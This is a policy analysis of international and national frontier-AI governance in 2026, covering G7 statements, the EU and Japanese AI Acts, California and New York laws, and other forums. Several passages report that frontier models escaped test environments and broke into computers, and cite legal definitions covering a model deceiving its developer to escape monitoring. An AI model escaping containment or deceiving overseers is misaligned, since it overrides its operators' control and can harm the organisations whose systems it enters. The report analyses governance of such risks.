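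In their G7 (2026) statement on growth, the leaders agreed to ask finance ministers and central bank governors to work on frontier AI with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. The subjects included financial stability, productivity and jobs.

The G7 Research Group judged that the digital commitments made at Evian were a smaller share of the total than in recent years but had more substance. Its view of their substance seems generous, because the executives' presence was new but the leaders mainly promised to assess the risks and coordinate more closely.

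The finance ministers followed up by meeting central bank governors in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. No date had been set, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

### The ministers' meeting of 20 October 2026

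Between June and October, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments, and alarm about AI grew. Canada wanted a new international institution to evaluate models before release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked to his G7 counterparts about this "technology stability board" on 22 September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the authorities that supervise banks and markets.

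Four weeks later, France's minister for AI and digital affairs held an online meeting of G7 ministers on AI security and the protection of children. All the members and the OECD attended. France then issued a chair's statement on AI security, which 春夏冬 summarised from the Japanese government's provisional translation.

| Subject | Agreed declaration, 29 May | Chair's statement, 20 October |
|---|---|---|
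| Faults in AI systems | Design flaws and cybersecurity weaknesses | Cybersecurity problems, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | The same two areas |
| Action by developers | Responsible approaches to design and development | Measures at every stage, before and after release |
| Incidents | Not covered | A coordinated approach to sharing information |
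| Coordination | Talks on comparing risk assessments | Use of existing bodies, and possibly a high-level group |

Loss of control means that a model acts in ways its operators did not intend and can no longer stop. The G7 had covered a related risk in 2023, when it included self-copying models in the code's list of risks. The ministers had left loss of control out in May, but a G7 document included it five months later, which is quick for this kind of diplomacy.

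The ministers discussed how developers could identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale. Actions 1 and 2 of the code already cover similar steps, and the ministers did not commit anyone to a particular measure.

The statement went further on incidents, saying that G7 members need a coordinated approach to identifying and understanding them and to sharing information about them. This approach would need a shared definition of an incident and a reporting deadline to work, and the code has neither. Without them, one government might hear about an escaped model within hours and another only later, from press reports.

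France did not take up Canada's idea of a new board in the statement. It proposed to draw on existing work, with the voluntary cooperation of developers and independent experts. The sources it named were:

- the international network of government bodies that test AI;
- standards organisations, especially ISO-IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC;
- the OECD's working party on AI governance;
- the Hiroshima reporting framework.

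春夏冬 considers this a good result for Japan, because a new institution would have started a contest over its design and leadership, whereas Japan can offer the Hiroshima process as it is. The Japanese minister, Fujii, told his colleagues that the process already served as a common basis for AI governance and had to respond nimbly to new risks. He also offered Japan's help evaluating risks and sharing information.

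The reporting framework is poorly suited to emergencies. Companies use it to describe their general practices about once a year, so an urgent warning, for example that a model had broken into a hospital's computers, would have to go through another channel. The reports could still show in advance which companies have a procedure for such incidents.

Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea also took part that day, but only in the discussion about children. All except Brazil were confirmed members of the Friends Group by then, yet membership did not get them into the G7's discussion of its most urgent subject.

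### Why a chair's statement carries less weight

All the members issue an agreed declaration jointly. Their officials negotiate the wording, and each government can refuse a sentence. A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, so the other governments can accept its general direction without adopting its wording. Neither is legally binding, but a journalist or another government can hold an American minister to the May declaration in a way they can't with a document France issued in its own name.

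The wording reflects this difference. In May, the ministers wrote that they "commend" the framework and "will initiate" talks. In October, they discussed measures and were able to explore options. The statement attributes to the French presidency alone the view that the risks and opportunities of frontier models are inherently global because the models cross borders.

Almost the same sentence appeared three weeks later in the Paris Call, a declaration that Macron presented to governments and AI companies on 9 November. This time the signatories adopted it as their own view. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom among them, but not the United States, Germany or Italy. The members have not explained why France used a chair's statement in October. One of those three countries may have blocked the sentence, or the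 short online meeting may have left no time to negotiate a declaration.

### The proposed high-level group

France also raised the option of a dedicated high-level group to connect the parts of the G7 that deal with frontier AI. The group would be particularly useful in a serious, fast-moving event that affects several fields at once. The statement's footnote lists four existing channels.

| Channel | Who takes part | Recent work on AI |
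|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Not specified in the statement | Not specified in the statement |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies | Took up AI in 2026; met in Paris on 27 May |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | Statement on AI and cybersecurity, September 2025 |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Part of the foreign ministers' track | Unconfirmed |

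These groups have different ministers and different priorities. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) describes itself as a platform for cybersecurity authorities to coordinate and share information, while the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) advises finance ministers and central bank governors on protecting the financial system. The finance ministers had discussed AI in Bangkok only five days before the digital ministers met, which made the case for connecting the groups clear. If a model found a way into the software that banks use, all four channels would have some reason to respond, and each might first call a different person at the company.

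A high-level group could reduce that confusion and would cost little, but it could not inspect a model or stop its release because those powers would stay with national governments. Canada's proposed board was more ambitious, as it would have evaluated models itself. 春夏冬 adds that Japan would have to decide in advance which of its ministries should attend, and other members probably have the same problem.

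The G7 has not announced a decision. On 5 November, French officials presented the results of the ministers' meetings to their Japanese counterparts in Tokyo. Nine days later, 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催* (2026) still described the group as one option. France's presidency ends on 31 December, so the United States, which holds the presidency in 2027, will probably decide.

### The American position and the limits of consensus

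The Trump administration has opposed international rules for AI since its first weeks. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the statement from an AI summit in Paris, and Vice President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. The United Kingdom did not sign either, but it objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

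Later US statements criticized international AI efforts more directly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House named the G7 and the OECD among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks. It complained that too many of these efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague "codes of conduct". That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to establish "centralized control and global governance of AI".

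The United States nevertheless joined the May 2026 declaration, which praised the Hiroshima reporting framework. The two positions are compatible because the framework is voluntary, no international body can use it to restrain an American company, and American companies are among its main participants. Washington may even find reporting to the OECD useful as an alternative to foreign regulation.

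The administration also accepts some control over frontier models. Its order to Anthropic in June was much tougher than anything in the code. But the administration resists letting other governments or international bodies decide, which helps explain why the United States did not sign the text at the November meeting in Paris. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Germany and Italy did not sign either, so a missing signature does not prove an objection in principle. The British government had refused the 2025 Paris text but accepted this one.

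American plans for AI during the 2027 G7 presidency are unconfirmed. In May, the digital ministers only welcomed the coming presidency. As chair, the United States could use the high-level group to coordinate responses to cyberattacks, in keeping with its concern with security. It could also leave the Hiroshima process off the agenda. Routine work would still continue for a while, since Japan plans a third Friends Group meeting in Tokyo on 17 and 18 February 2027 and the OECD will still be collecting reports. Other members are also turning to other forums. The United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

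For at least the next year, G7 members can probably agree on exercises, comparisons of testing methods and some exchange of information about incidents. These would be valuable in a crisis. The finance ministers may be best placed to organise this work, because the leaders have already given them a task and Bessent has shown an interest. A stricter code is much less likely, since it would need the agreement of the US administration, which has specifically objected to codes of conduct.

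## How the voluntary code connects to laws and technical standards

A voluntary code can gain legal force without being amended. Legislators can copy its terms, regulators can accept reports on it as evidence, and buyers can write it into contracts. Standards bodies can turn it into requirements that auditors can test, and courts can use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. With the Hiroshima code, only the copying by legislators has clearly happened, and only in part. The code influenced the European Union's AI Act and Japan's official guidance, but none of the main laws on frontier AI appears to require companies to follow it or let them use compliance with it as a defence.

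CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* predicted several of these routes in 2024. It expected contracts to refer to the code and courts to consider it in liability cases, and it identified an opportunity to use the code in the AI policy of each G7 country it examined. Several of these opportunities soon disappeared. Canada's AI bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI that same month, and the United Kingdom delayed its planned bill on frontier AI. That left the European Union and Japan as the main places where the code could still become part of the law.

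### The European Union's AI Act

CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that members of the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act said the Hiroshima code directly inspired some sections, including the provision on codes of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. The final text of that provision, *Article 56* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the EU's AI Office to encourage such codes "taking into account international approaches". CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the first draft of the EU code repeated this principle several times, and also describes the Act as inspired by the Hiroshima code.

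This is decent but limited evidence of influence. It rests largely on what politicians told a think tank, in a paper that the Japanese government paid for. The phrase in Article 56 does not name the G7, and a drafter could satisfy it by reading the Hiroshima code and then writing something quite different.

The parliamentarians wanted a stronger link and supported a "presumption of conformity", under which the EU would treat a company that followed a more developed Hiroshima code as meeting the EU's code of practice. That would have given the G7's text legal weight in Europe. But CSIS considered the 11 actions "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement" without more detail, and calculated that the G7 had about 11 months, until February 2025, to supply it. The G7 spent that time on the reporting framework, which opened in February 2025. The G7 left its code unchanged, and the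 EU wrote its own.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU code, which involved more than 1,000 participants and took 11 months. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Companies do not have to sign it, but the Act's duties bind them either way. A company that does not sign has to prove compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny (Prović, *From Code to Compliance*, 2025). A Hiroshima report could be part of that proof, though there is no sign that the Commission has given such reports any official status.

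The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can request information, demand access to a model, order its recall and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has fined anyone under these rules.

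Prović argues that the EU code gives legal weight to norms governments had already agreed on, including those of the Hiroshima process, and that only its copyright rules come from specifically European law. Prović worked for the AI Office and so had some reason to present the code as uncontroversial, but the texts largely support the argument. The EU and Hiroshima codes both call for risk assessment throughout a model's life, outside testing and protection of model weights.

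The EU code is far more precise than the G7 code about what companies must do after assessing a risk. The G7 left companies to decide which risks are "unreasonable". The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to define tiers of risk in advance, justify them, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. Signatories must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier that any of their models has reached. If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act initially identifies by the computing power used in training. The drafters had five to 15 companies in mind, but the threshold would have covered about 33 models in mid-2025.

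Judging by the two lists of participants, a link to binding law seems to attract companies that the Hiroshima process has not. The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole EU code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Neither IBM nor xAI appeared in the first Hiroshima reports or the later pledges. Meta is not on any of these lists, but the AI Act still applies to any general-purpose model it offers in the EU.

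### Japan's AI Act and the guideline of December 2025

Japan has used the Hiroshima documents more directly than any other country. According to CSIS, the government built the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI into its AI Guidelines for Business, a tool for managing risk that, like the Hiroshima code, is voluntary.

Japan's parliament then passed an AI Act in May 2025. The Act, now in force, sets no fines for companies that misuse AI or ignore official guidance. On 19 December 2025, the government's AI Strategy Headquarters adopted a guideline under Article 13 of the Act. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the guideline follows the purpose of "international norms" and is meant to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone who develops or uses AI. Under the guideline, businesses whose AI products could affect many people should draw on international norms, technical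 standards and existing guidelines. The ministry's summary does not name the norms, but they probably include the Hiroshima code.

The code therefore has some basis in Japanese legislation, but a company that disregards it faces no new penalty. That basis may still matter because companies in Japan tend to follow official guidelines.

In February 2024 Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed a stricter law, with seven mandatory measures for developers of the most powerful foundation models, including outside checks for vulnerabilities and disclosure of model specifications. CSIS thought the Hiroshima code could help put those measures into practice. The government chose a lighter approach, and in its AI plan of 23 December 2025 it aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Japan started the Hiroshima process but has not made the code binding,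 so other members of the Friends Group have little reason to do so first.

### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that train foundation models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which created the act, acknowledges that the major developers had voluntarily made it normal to publish safety policies. But it finds that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public, and concludes that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. Bogen and colleagues criticised the first Hiroshima reports on similar grounds.

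The Californian law doesn't name the Hiroshima code, but it could give the code some legal effect. Large developers must publish a safety policy that explains, among other things, how they incorporate international standards and industry best practices, and the state can fine a developer for breaking its own policy. If a developer promised in that policy to carry out the code's 11 actions, the state could enforce that promise, at least where the wording was clear enough.

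California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. As worded, the prohibition is not limited to documents that the law requires, so a large developer could be fined up to $1 million for a false answer about catastrophic risk in its Hiroshima report, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A court might read the prohibition more narrowly. The OECD could only remove the company from its list. Neither is known to have happened.

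California regulators can't accept a Hiroshima report in place of an incident report to the state. The law lets them accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, but it has no such provision for international schemes. California also requires a report with details of each new model by the day of its release. A Hiroshima report would be a poor substitute for this too, because the OECD collects general answers once a year.

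New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to Californian law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the American law firm DWT. New York sets a tighter deadline than California for reporting critical incidents, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A new state office can write further rules. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027.

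The state laws may not last in their present form. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The firm later described the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York was still preparing to enforce its law in November 2026.

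By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The news site Transformer reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. None has passed. California and New York cannot accept compliance with the Hiroshima framework in place of their own incident-reporting rules, but they could accept compliance with a strict federal reporting duty if Congress created one.

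### Technical standards, contracts and courts

A standards body could make the code more precise without legislation. Under action 6, for example, developers should have "robust security controls", which is too vague for an auditor to test. A technical standard could specify who may access model weights, which records the company must keep and how often it must review them. An auditor could then certify companies that meet those requirements.

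No technical standard is known to derive from the Hiroshima code. The best-known international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, only weeks after the code, so the code is very unlikely to have been its source. CSIS instead proposed that future versions of the code draw on ISO/IEC 42001, established information security standards and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute.

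Companies that follow the harmonised standards of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC will have a safe harbour under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Illusion of International Consensus* (2024). Signatories of the EU code may also be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. The Hiroshima code's drafters encouraged developers, in action 10, to help write technical standards. This may be a more effective way to bring Hiroshima ideas into European law than asking regulators to recognise the code itself, but it would be slow. Prović notes that European standards can take years, which is why the EU needed a code of practice in the meantime.

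Buyers such as banks and ministries could act faster by making a Hiroshima report a contract condition for any company selling them an AI system. A false statement in the report could then become a breach of contract. There is no confirmed example of such a condition. The Japanese government is a likely candidate to use one, since its Digital Agency has a guideline on buying and using generative AI, but it is unconfirmed whether the agency asks suppliers in that guideline to file a report.

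Requiring a company only to file a report would give a buyer little protection, because an OECD listing is not a certification. Copying specific answers from the report into the contract would protect the buyer better. For instance, a customer of OpenAI could ask the company to guarantee the secure testing it described in its 2025 report.

A court could use the code in a negligence claim, where the injured party usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Industry codes can help a judge decide what a careful company would have done. If a model escaped and damaged an organisation's computers, the organisation could cite the reference to "secure environments" in action 1, especially if the developer had endorsed the code. The developer could reply that the phrase is too vague to set a standard, or cite the code in its own defence. No known court ruling addresses these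 arguments.

### Anthropic's safety policy under three sets of rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how the company manages severe risks from its models, shows how the different duties fit together. Anthropic publishes the policy and reports on its implementation through the Hiroshima framework, according to its entry in the Friends Group's action plan. The company has also signed the EU code. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists it among the developers that must register in New York, where the thresholds for computing power and revenue are almost the same as California's.

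| | Hiroshima reporting framework | EU code of practice | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Signing is optional, but the AI Act is binding | Binding |
| Content of the policy | Answers about how the company identifies and manages risk; links are acceptable | Risk tiers and the reasons for them, safeguards for each tier, forecasts, people responsible | Ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessment, security of unreleased weights and internal use |
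| Content for each new model | No separate report | Report on the model's systemic risks and safeguards | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Deadline for the policy | At least every 12 months | Final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market; to the AI Office within five business days | Yearly review; publication of material changes within 30 days |
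| Deadline for the model report | None | Before the model goes on the market | By the time of release |
| Main recipient | The public | The AI Office, without redactions | The public, with redactions where necessary |
| Who checks | OECD staff, for eligibility, completeness and working links | The AI Office | The attorney general, who can sue |
| Penalty | Removal from the list | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the AI Act; possible withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation |

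The source for the EU deadline for the model report is BCLP, a law firm. The other EU deadlines are in the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, under which companies should also finalize the policy within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model falls under the systemic-risk rules.

Suppose Anthropic decided in March to weaken one of the safeguards in its policy. Under the EU code, it would record the change and the reasons for it in a changelog, and send the new text to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. In California, it would have 30 days to publish the new policy with a justification. The OECD might learn of the change only from the next annual report.

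The fines also differ greatly. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a 3 per cent fine would be $300 million, 300 times the Californian maximum for one violation. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company of that size, though a public lawsuit by the attorney general might.

California, like the OECD, relies on developers' accounts of their own work. No official has to approve a safety policy or verify a developer's test results before release, but the state can punish developers for false statements and broken promises. It also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The OECD cannot protect people who expose an inaccurate report.

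California's law also covers models that a company keeps for internal use, an area where the Hiroshima code is weak. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York has the same requirement, except that the company and the state must agree on any different schedule. Both states treat these summaries as confidential, so the public still learns little about internal models.

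California's law might not have required Anthropic to report its models' break-ins in 2026. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nothing Anthropic disclosed clearly meets this definition. Action 4 of the code covers more kinds of incident than the law, but does not require anyone to report them.

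### The comparison with ASEAN's guide

Singapore and Japan are comparing the Hiroshima code with the Expanded ASEAN Guide, which extends Southeast Asian governments' voluntary advice on AI to generative systems. The comparison is a project of an ASEAN working group on AI governance that Singapore chairs. The Friends Group announced the project in March 2026, but there is no confirmed published result.

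Officials call such a comparison a mapping. They take each recommendation in one document, look for its nearest equivalent in the other, and record whether the two match, partly overlap or differ. A Malaysian developer that already follows the ASEAN guide could use the mapping to see which Hiroshima questions it can answer with existing records and where it needs to do more.

The mapping would have no legal force, because both documents are voluntary, but governments could use it when they draft laws. If Thailand or Viet Nam wrote the shared parts into legislation, companies that had followed either document would have less to change. Agustina Callegari and Khalid Alaamer of the World Economic Forum see wider benefits for the region. Their article, *Diverging paths to AI governance*, describes a 2025 discussion in Kuala Lumpur on how the Hiroshima process supports ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap,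 but it does not identify a rule that any ASEAN government has changed as a result.

### Whether the code makes legal systems interoperable

Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) compared AI regulation across the G7 and found "a high degree of interoperability" between the national frameworks and the code's principles. Callegari and Alaamer go further, calling the process a "living interoperability layer" that could become the backbone of global AI governance. The economic argument for such a role is sound because most companies that develop advanced AI are based in G7 countries and sell in several markets.

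Even where rules are similar, work done under one system counts in another only if the regulator there accepts a foreign report or test in place of its own requirement. Partnership on AI (2024) says that close alignment between policies can make this mutual recognition possible, which implies that alignment alone does not achieve it. Anthropic, for example, can use the same safety tests and much of the same text for the OECD, the AI Office and California, but it has to satisfy each of them separately, and filing with the OECD does not release it from any duty to the other two.

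The G7 code is also probably not the main reason for the similarities. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before the G7 released the code. Prović notes that the safety policy required by the EU code resembles Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier policies. California's lawmakers also built on developers' existing practices. The companies' own policies may therefore have contributed as much to the similarities as the G7 did. The references to EU law in the Hiroshima reports suggest that EU law also influenced the Hiroshima process.

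Binding laws have arguably overtaken the code where it matters most. The largest developers now face more detailed duties on severe risks, with deadlines and fines, in Europe and California, and will in New York from January. For those companies, a Hiroshima report adds little to what regulators already require. CSIS, which strongly favours the process, conceded in 2024 that the code lacked the detail to serve as useful guidance.

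However, the laws are narrower than the code. California's law deals with catastrophic risk and has no requirements on watermarks, biased outputs or digital literacy. It does not apply to developers below its computing threshold, and many countries in the Friends Group have no AI law. In those countries, the Hiroshima framework can give small companies a recognised way to describe their practices and governments a starting point for rules. These uses are valuable, but the G7's original purpose was to guide the developers of the most advanced systems.

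## Other forums that seek to shape global AI rules

Several other international efforts overlap with the Hiroshima process. The United Nations has a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, and governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. The Council of Europe has written an AI treaty, a group of governments runs a network for testing AI models, and China founded an AI organisation in Shanghai in July 2026. Many Friends Group members take part in more than one of these efforts.

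### The United Nations' panel and dialogue

All 193 UN member states can take part in the UN's work on AI. The General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on the subject by consensus in 2024. The second, which China proposed, was about helping developing countries build their capacity to use AI. It had 145 co-sponsors, including the G7 countries, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan.

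In September 2024, governments also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Under the compact, they agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI, start a global dialogue and consider ways to pay for training, according to slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The General Assembly settled the terms of the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

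The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Their job is to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report. They are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and military AI is outside their remit. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others, and has no power to set rules.

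At the dialogue in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported this, citing Reuters. As reported, neither position said much about how developers should test dangerous models.

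The panel is more likely to take up that question. One of its co-chairs is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned for years about the most capable systems. On 23 September 2026 he told a UN Security Council session called by France that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Japan Today's *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also asked governments to work together.

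Unlike the panel, the Security Council can adopt binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. The day before the session, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. A binding resolution is therefore very unlikely while he is in office.

Large forums can struggle to agree even on non-binding texts. When G20 digital ministers met in Cape Town in September 2025, South Africa had to issue a chair's statement because the United States and others objected to a joint declaration, according to the Japanese slides.

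### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no fixed membership. The host invites governments, companies and researchers, and each government decides whether to sign the declaration.

| Summit | Date | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | November 2023 | United Kingdom |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | France and India |
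| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | India |

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by Bengio. He also has a leading role in the UN's scientific review of AI, which will probably cover much of the same evidence.

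The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises on frontier models. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies agreed to publish safety policies and set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Hiroshima code has no equivalent commitment to stop. The signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, as well as Meta and xAI, neither of which reported in the first Hiroshima round. But the commitments are voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and no official body checks whether companies comply.

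Safety became less prominent at the next two summits. In Paris, France widened the agenda to jobs, the environment and access to AI, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement. India focused on the benefits of AI for development. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it was also voluntary. More countries have signed the summit statements over time, but they have asked less of the companies that build the most capable models.

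### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Unlike the Hiroshima documents, it is a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it.

Non-European countries including Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the United States helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have signed it. But the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it is unconfirmed whether this has happened.

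The convention requires states to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have procedures for assessing risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban uses incompatible with human rights. For example, if a public authority used AI to decide on welfare payments, an applicant should be able to get enough information to challenge the decision.

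These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, each state can either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks in some other way. A state could therefore ratify the convention without imposing the same duties on a frontier developer as on its own ministries.

The convention is also poorly suited to the dangers that have worried the G7 in 2026. It has no separate rules for the most capable models. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover a model that broke into a company's computers during a test, but its negotiators were mainly concerned with AI systems treating people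 unfairly. The Hiroshima Process has less legal force but explicitly covers weapons, hacking and self-copying models.

### The network of government testing bodies

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the government bodies that test AI models. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The idea came from the Seoul summit, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten also belong to the Friends Group.

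The network's work is technical. In joint exercises, several members run the same tests on the same models and compare the results. They have tested models in different languages and looked at how AI agents handle tasks involving fraud, private data and cybersecurity. Two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they word the instructions differently or give it different tools. Without common methods, a government can't tell whether one model is safer than another or was just given an easier test.

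Of all these forums, the network deals most directly with the most capable models, but it doesn't write rules for them and its findings aren't binding. Members need either a developer's cooperation or a national law to examine an unreleased model. The new name reflects a narrower purpose, since "measurement" commits governments to less than "safety" does. The name probably also makes the network easier for the Trump administration to support.

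The network could also strengthen the Hiroshima process, because its members can run the kinds of tests that companies only describe in their reports. In May, G7 ministers planned comparisons of risk assessments, and the network has much of the expertise needed for them.

### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms the number and names six of the founders: China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026) names all the founders except Pakistan. The combined list matches the breakdown in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*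 (2026), which counts ten African and 12 Asian countries.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Founders, 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July | Confirmed members of the Friends Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| East and Southeast Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Viet Nam | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Viet Nam |
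| Central and South Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | None | None |
| Middle East | Oman | Iran | None |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | Kenya, Senegal |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | None |
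| **Total** | **29** | **8** | **9** |

The founding agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Indonesian government said it covers civilian AI, according to MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026).

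Sources disagree on whether the organisation is part of the UN system. ANTARA's *Indonesia strengthens AI governance through WAICO membership* describes it as established under the UN framework. But the Chinese ministry calls it independent, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, but this did not make the organisation a UN body.

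The agreement is a treaty, but it isn't known to impose any duty on AI developers or to require members to regulate them. The number of signatories that have ratified it is unconfirmed.

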